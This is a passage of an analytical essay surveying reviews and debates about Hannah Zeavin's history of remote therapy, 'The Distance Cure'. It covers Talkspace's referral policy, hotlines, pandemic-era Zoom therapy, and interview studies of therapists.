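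Therapists lost information they would have picked up in an office without trying, such as whether a patient had washed or was drunk. California produced the first regulatory framework for "cybertherapy" in 1996. Clinicians who favoured cybertherapy hoped it would succeed where community mental health care had failed. The asylums had closed, and the local services meant to replace them had never received enough money.

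Talkspace, founded in 2012, turned written treatment into a mass product. "Help is no longer hard to find", Zeavin writes, but good help may be. She tried the app herself, and she criticizes it partly for its evidence. The study that the company constantly cites in support of its model had 57 participants and measured their progress on a rather nonspecific scale. A study that small can't establish that the service works for its customers in general, though it doesn't show that the service fails them either.

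Her other criticism is more damaging. Talkspace refers out any patient who mentions suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or sexual assault (p. 213, as Ellcessor reports). The policy has a practical defence, since a therapist who answers messages hours later is badly placed to deal with an emergency. But patients who know the rule have a reason to hide these problems, and those who don't know it may lose their therapist just after disclosing them. In Zeavin's account of distanced intimacy, distance makes disclosure safe, but on Talkspace disclosure can end the treatment. Varah and Mayes used the telephone, an older and simpler technology, to reach the kind of people Talkspace refers out.

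Zeavin blames the business model more than the medium. She told Friedman that the trouble begins when a company calls a patient a "user" or a "consumer", and that many apps sell themselves to employers as a way to recover the money depression costs them. An app that offers "wellness" or "coaching" may do some good, she said, but it is not therapy and is not regulated as such. Carr adds that platforms give therapists as many cases as possible for as little pay as possible. He also reports that one company, everbliss, shut down and left its patients without care.

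### When everyone was at a distance

By June 2020, the date of Zeavin's coda, therapists who had never chosen to work remotely were doing so all day. Some hated Zoom, she told Williams, but many were shocked by how intimate it could be. Patients took calls in bathrooms and parked cars, or looked after children in the living room during the session. Before the pandemic, the therapist provided the room, and with it much of the frame. Now patients had to find a private place themselves, and those who couldn't could speak less freely.

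The change did not reach everyone equally. Inpatient treatment could not move entirely to Zoom, and the addiction counsellor Arribas-Ayllon interviewed had clients with a telephone but no computer. Zeavin had already observed that, in earlier crises, remote care did new harm to people who lacked access to the medium.

According to Carr's summary of the coda, Zeavin argues that a therapy's problems often come from caring more about where it happens than about what it achieves. This is a sensible reply to anyone who blamed the screen for everything wrong with therapy in 2020, but it is slightly awkward in a book that is mostly about settings and contains little about outcomes.

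*The Distance Cure* ends with a reference to *The Shockwave Rider*, John Brunner's science fiction novel about a society under total government control. In the novel, a collective runs a telephone service called the hearing aid. Callers scream or talk without stopping, and the operators listen and never talk back. Zeavin told Friedman that the idea stayed with her because even when people imagine the worst possible society, they include some form of help at a distance.

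## What did reviewers accept, and what did they dispute?

Zeavin criticises psychoanalysts for ignoring their own history of remote treatment, yet her website says the book won the American Psychoanalytic Association's Courage to Dream Book Prize for 2022. Strong mentions that she had been a fellow of the association, so she was not a complete outsider. In the New Statesman's *Books of the year* (2021), the writer Richard Seymour chose *The Distance Cure* and called it "remarkable". This was his own choice, and the magazine listed its twenty best books of the year separately. Reviews appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the Times Literary Supplement, Engineering & Technology and two journals of medical and behavioural history. Stephen Frosh (2022) reviewed the book for Psychoanalysis, Culture & Society. In March 2024 the website Somatosphere (2024) held a forum in which five scholars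 discussed it alongside *The Doctor Who Wasn't There*, Jeremy Greene's history of telemedicine.

Most reviewers accepted Zeavin's claim that distance alone does not make therapy worse. Even Danielle Carr, who criticises the book at length in The Nation, thinks it "successfully argues" this, but adds that remote therapy isn't necessarily better either. Ellcessor likewise concludes that remote therapy can be good but often isn't. Strong, writing for other counsellors, accepts that clients still seemed to benefit when sessions moved to video in the pandemic. The main dissenter was the essayist in The Point, who as a patient found remote group therapy inadequate "solely because of the distance".

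### If presence is the wrong test, what is the right one?

Zeavin rejects ranking forms of therapy such as video calls, apps and hotlines by how close they come to an office visit. That ranking assumes that physical presence makes therapy work. Carr agrees with her but complains that she offers no other basis for choosing a form of therapy.

Carr's clearest example is the hotline. Bernard Mayes's service and the megachurches' recruiting lines both relied on volunteers and a telephone, so neither the medium nor the distance can explain why one was better. Carr argues that we have to ask who runs a service, for whom and why. Carr also doubts that anyone with other options would choose to have unpaid volunteers answer calls from people about to kill themselves.

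This example reflects a trade-off between access and quality that Carr finds in almost every chapter. If the authorities relax the qualifications for therapists, more people can get help, perhaps from someone in their own community and outside a medical system that Carr calls racist and classist. But relaxed rules also let in people who mainly want to make money or win converts. Stricter rules make help scarcer and leave patients with a psychiatric profession that Carr also distrusts, because it prescribes dubious drugs to people whose distress has social causes. Carr doesn't say how strict the rules should be, but wants historians of therapy to have an opinion.

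Carr objects that grouping therapies by what they have in common, as Zeavin does with "mass intimacy" and "auto-intimacy", makes it harder to tell the good ones from the bad. Carr thinks the matter is urgent because investors are already settling it. The American health care law of 2010 required most insurers to cover mental health, and clinics could not treat all the newly insured patients who sought help. Companies such as Talkspace and BetterHelp hired therapists as gig workers to treat them. Carr also cites a March 2022 Businessweek investigation into Cerebral, a start-up that prescribes psychiatric drugs online. Its prescribers felt pressure from managers and patient ratings to prescribe more freely, and its patients had to change therapists repeatedly because burned-out staff kept leaving.

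Zeavin generally replies to such criticism that she isn't promoting teletherapy, and she spoke to Williams about its harms as well as its benefits. In her contribution to the 2024 forum, she describes her account of distanced intimacy as a response to the idea that contact across distance is "always less useful, or useless". She can refute that idea with some cases in which distance helped, which she has, without ranking the other cases.

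Carr complains that readers can't tell from the book which radio programmes or hotlines Zeavin would endorse. Carr never accuses her of promoting teletherapy, and even says that her journalism rules out any secret sympathy for megachurches. Ellcessor suggests a better answer by taking from the book a caution to ask exactly what help a service offers and what limits it enforces. Talkspace does badly on this rough test because of its rule on suicidal patients, and so does a church that answers a call for help to gain a member. The test doesn't settle Carr's trade-off, however, since an honest service run by amateurs can pass it and still give poor care.

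Saying that therapy apps trade quality of care for wider access may also give the companies too much credit. An essay in Future points out that apps advertised as widening access are often available only through an employer's insurance or at the patient's own expense, so some are not much cheaper than ordinary therapy. Patients who use those apps may accept worse care and gain little access in return. In his own essay for Somatosphere's *Media Medica* forum, Greene adds that new medical technology often replaces the paternalism of doctors with that of technology companies. So looser professional rules don't necessarily give patients or their communities more control.

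### Presence and healing

Wurgaft, in Bookforum, thinks Zeavin keeps approaching but never quite asks a deeper question about how presence relates to healing. Readers who believe that nobody heals without an office visit will see her history as one long decline, ending with therapists and patients exchanging digital representations of feelings through a company's portal. Wurgaft, who undergoes psychoanalysis by telephone, doesn't take this view, but he worries about which forms of human attention will disappear so that some people can get rich.

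Sherry Turkle tells the best-known story of decline. In Carr's summary of *Life on the Screen* and *Reclaiming Conversation*, people have lost in-person conversation to machines. Arribas-Ayllon cites Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) alongside Gillian Isaacs Russell and Todd Essig, two of the psychoanalytic critics who regard remote sessions as simulations. Russell adds that keeping up the illusion takes mental effort, and that the therapist becomes less able to "hold" the patient, meaning to provide a setting that feels safe. Carr calls Turkle's position "boomer orthodoxy" and says that people who went online in their teens will find Zeavin "bracingly reasonable", which may be true but doesn't answer Turkle's argument.

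Zeavin would distinguish a patient on a video call, who talks through a machine to somebody who is listening, from a user of ELIZA, who talks to the machine itself. She shares some of Turkle's unease about talking to machines. According to The Point, she criticizes apps that risk turning therapy into a pleasant game, such as Wysa, which offers users a cartoon penguin to cheer them up. She disagrees with Turkle mainly about video calls and telephones. Turkle could accept Zeavin's point that conversation in a room is mediated too, and still hold that a shared room is the best medium people have and that they are giving it up.

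The essay in The Point offers some evidence for Turkle's side. In group-analytic therapy, patients work through their feelings about seven or eight other people as well as the therapist, and the writer had joined a group because of trouble relating to others. Zeavin writes that remote therapy can help people develop "the ability to tolerate being alone". The writer replies that for this group, "Being alone is the easy part." On Zoom, members could hide by turning off their cameras or sitting further back, and one admitted to doodling out of view. They grew polite and avoided conflict, which was unhelpful because the therapy depends on people reacting to one another. When the group met in person again, the writer felt boredom as physical discomfort and could talk about it, instead of looking out of the window as at home. This was only one session, which everyone had anticipated for months,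 and the writer expects later ones to feel more routine. Still, someone who finds it hard to sit in a room with other people probably needs to practise it.

Molly Merson, a psychoanalyst, describes the opposite case in *Finding Intimacy, the Unconscious, and Embodied Place in the ‘Limbo-space’ of Telepsychoanalysis*. One of Merson's patients, who feared abandonment, couldn't bear telephone sessions at first and stopped treatment when the pandemic began. After returning, the patient found that meeting in person had felt too close and that the barrier of the telephone made honesty easier. For three months the call cut out at exactly the same time in every session, and Merson always rang straight back. They had long used the phrase "the drop" for the patient's feeling of having the ground taken away. When Merson eventually connected the dropped calls with it, the patient burst into tears and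 said, "you call right back". Merson reports that the call never dropped again and is inclined to credit the unconscious. A fault in the telephone service seems likelier, but the dropped calls gave Merson a chance to show the patient repeatedly that a break in contact need not be permanent.

Merson uses Zeavin's term for this and rejects some colleagues' view that remote analysis is a lesser model, but says that remote analysis doesn't suit every pair of analyst and patient. A few patients left the practice because they feared surveillance, felt disembodied or needed the trip to the office as a reason to go out. Merson cannot know how the telephone patients would have done in person. These cases suggest that the value of presence depends on what the patient finds difficult, since Merson's patient was overwhelmed by closeness and the members of the therapy group avoided it too easily.

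### Twenty-five therapists in lockdown

Arribas-Ayllon tested Zeavin's idea on a larger group. Between August and October 2020 he interviewed 25 therapists in Britain about the first lockdown, for one to two hours each. Sixteen worked in private practice, eleven for non-profit organisations and eight for public bodies such as the National Health Service, and some worked in more than one sector.

Those who worked with people in the hardest circumstances described the greatest losses. A family therapist in northern England met asylum-seeking families through a single smartphone, with an interpreter. Each family had to squeeze together to fit in the picture, so she could hardly ask one of them why he was angry with the person pressed against him. Whoever held the phone also had some power over the conversation. A trauma therapist steered one client away from his worst memories because his wife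 and children were downstairs and she didn't want those memories "left in his bedroom". The addiction counsellor who missed seeing his clients' faces said more of them had relapsed. At least half of the 25, including nearly all who worked for charities, described what they were doing as "less than" therapy.

Other therapists were surprised by what they gained. One leaned towards the camera when she wanted to work closely, and felt bold enough to tell a client who avoided eye contact to look at her, which she said would have felt far more intrusive in a room. Another of her clients had talked about hoarding, and now she could see his home and ask how he got across the room. A child therapist had expected only to keep in touch with his patients, but one girl performed magic shows for him in her garden. A sex therapist found that people disclosed very personal things more easily and that the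 work went "deeper, faster". This therapist also said, "I need that distance away from me", so Zeavin's shield may protect the listener as well as the speaker.

Arribas-Ayllon takes the gains as support for distanced intimacy. He attributes the losses mainly to the therapists' lack of control over what was happening around their clients. His interviews suggest that distance can protect patients only if they have privacy, a condition that Zeavin's definition leaves out. It can't protect an asylum seeker who shares a sofa and a telephone with the relative she needs to talk about.

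The study can't show whether any patient got better, or felt as close to the therapist as the therapist felt to them, because Arribas-Ayllon interviewed only therapists. All 25 were white and broadly middle class. He recruited them through professional networks and personal referrals, so their answers don't show how common any of these experiences were. It is also hard to separate the effects of remote therapy from those of the lockdown. The addiction counsellor himself connected the relapses with putting people "under house arrest for 6 months", which better video wouldn't have changed. Poverty complicates the comparison too, because charities' clients were more likely to have severe problems as well as poor equipment and crowded homes. Arribas-Ayllon cites a 2021 review by Poletti and colleagues and says that evidence for the efficacy of remote therapy is growing. Outcome studies bear more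 directly on Wurgaft's question than the interviews or Zeavin's archives do.

### How broad can "therapy" and "media" be?

Strong finds the words "therapy" and "therapeutic" "somewhat loosely used" in *The Distance Cure*. Zeavin's definition of teletherapy leaves open what makes an interaction therapeutic. Strong expects practitioners to wonder why they are reading about Winnicott's advice on raising children or about volunteers on a rape crisis line. Strong thinks Zeavin takes her usage from the public, many of whom have turned to radio hosts, television evangelists and self-help programs for help.

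Zeavin has good reason to start with the public. Therapists have written most histories of therapy, as Strong notes, and a historian who counted only what therapists recognise would leave out most remote help. Strong found Zeavin's focus on clients useful for this reason. But people's willingness to seek help somewhere doesn't make what they find there therapy. Many people called Laura Schlessinger, and many call astrologers. Zeavin's history would lose very little if she called all of these "help", a word she often uses anyway, and kept "therapy" for a relationship that at least aims to treat somebody.

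Carr makes a similar complaint about "media", a concept so "vertiginously broad" that it covers both a chat over lunch and a transatlantic telephone line. Seymour, who praises the book in the New Statesman, counts ritual, appointments and money as mediation, and says that what is true of the analytic relationship is also true, "differently", of all relationships. If so, being mediated doesn't distinguish one therapy from another, or therapy from other relationships.

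The claim that all therapy is mediated still refutes the argument that remote therapy must be worse because something stands between the two people, but it doesn't refute the argument that a particular medium conveys too little. Similarly, pointing out that all food is processed, if washing and cooking count, answers someone who objects to processing as such, but doesn't show that any particular processed food is good. Comparing a telephone session with an office session requires looking at what each allows, and Zeavin's chapters are most informative when she does this.

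The claim also does not show that therapy was always remote. This is easy to overlook because "distance" can mean either the reserve between two people or the kilometres between Vienna and Berlin. The Point moves from one meaning to the other when it summarises Zeavin as arguing that the separation found in remote therapy was present in talking cures from the beginning. Zeavin encourages this reading. She told Mad in America that the triad had always been present and, moments later, that teletherapy is "as old as the history of therapy itself". This goes further than her usual claim that teletherapy is as old as psychoanalysis, because therapy existed before Freud.

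Zeavin puts the point more carefully in her forum essay, writing that in-person and distant treatment "have long informed each other". Letters, hotlines and case notes can support that historical claim, which doesn't require every analyst to have worked remotely.

### A North Atlantic history

Zeavin calls the book a "transnational social history" on her website, but Ellcessor finds it limited to Western, English-speaking settings. Ellcessor also notes that Zeavin passes quickly over the history of therapy itself, including the decline of psychoanalysis, the dominance of cognitive behavioural therapy and the influence of licensing and insurance. Readers who don't know this history may credit the telephone or the computer with changes that insurers helped bring about.

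In the Somatosphere forum, Greene raised the geographical objection against both Zeavin's book and his own. He was surprised that none of the five contributors had called the two books "so very American", or at best North Atlantic. He found this narrowness ironic, because people claim that electronic media abolish distance. He did not apologize for it, since he and Zeavin were both finishing their books during a pandemic, but he hoped others would write about the places they left out. The forum was a friendly one in which one contributor, Mar Hicks, had endorsed Zeavin's book before publication, and Greene and Zeavin had been discussing their research for years.

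Zeavin contrasts Greene's focus on the United States with her own account of a technique that began in Freud's office and "traveled quite widely". She has a point against Ellcessor's wording, since Freud and Fliess corresponded in German and she discusses an asylum in Blida, Algeria. But the hotlines and therapy programs in her later chapters are mostly American. She attributes some gaps to the surviving records, which are incomplete and too revealing. For example, detailed logs of calls to suicide hotlines survive, but the only record of what Winnicott's listeners thought of him is some fan letters.

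The narrow geography does little to weaken the claim that therapy is always mediated, since people need a medium to communicate in any country. It matters more when Zeavin explains why remote help exists, because she attributes much of it to the high price of ordinary therapy. That explanation is natural in the United States but works less well for the Samaritans, since Chad Varah started taking calls five years after Britain introduced a free health service. Attempted suicide was still a crime in England at the time, so his callers had good reason to want an anonymous listener, whatever a therapist cost.
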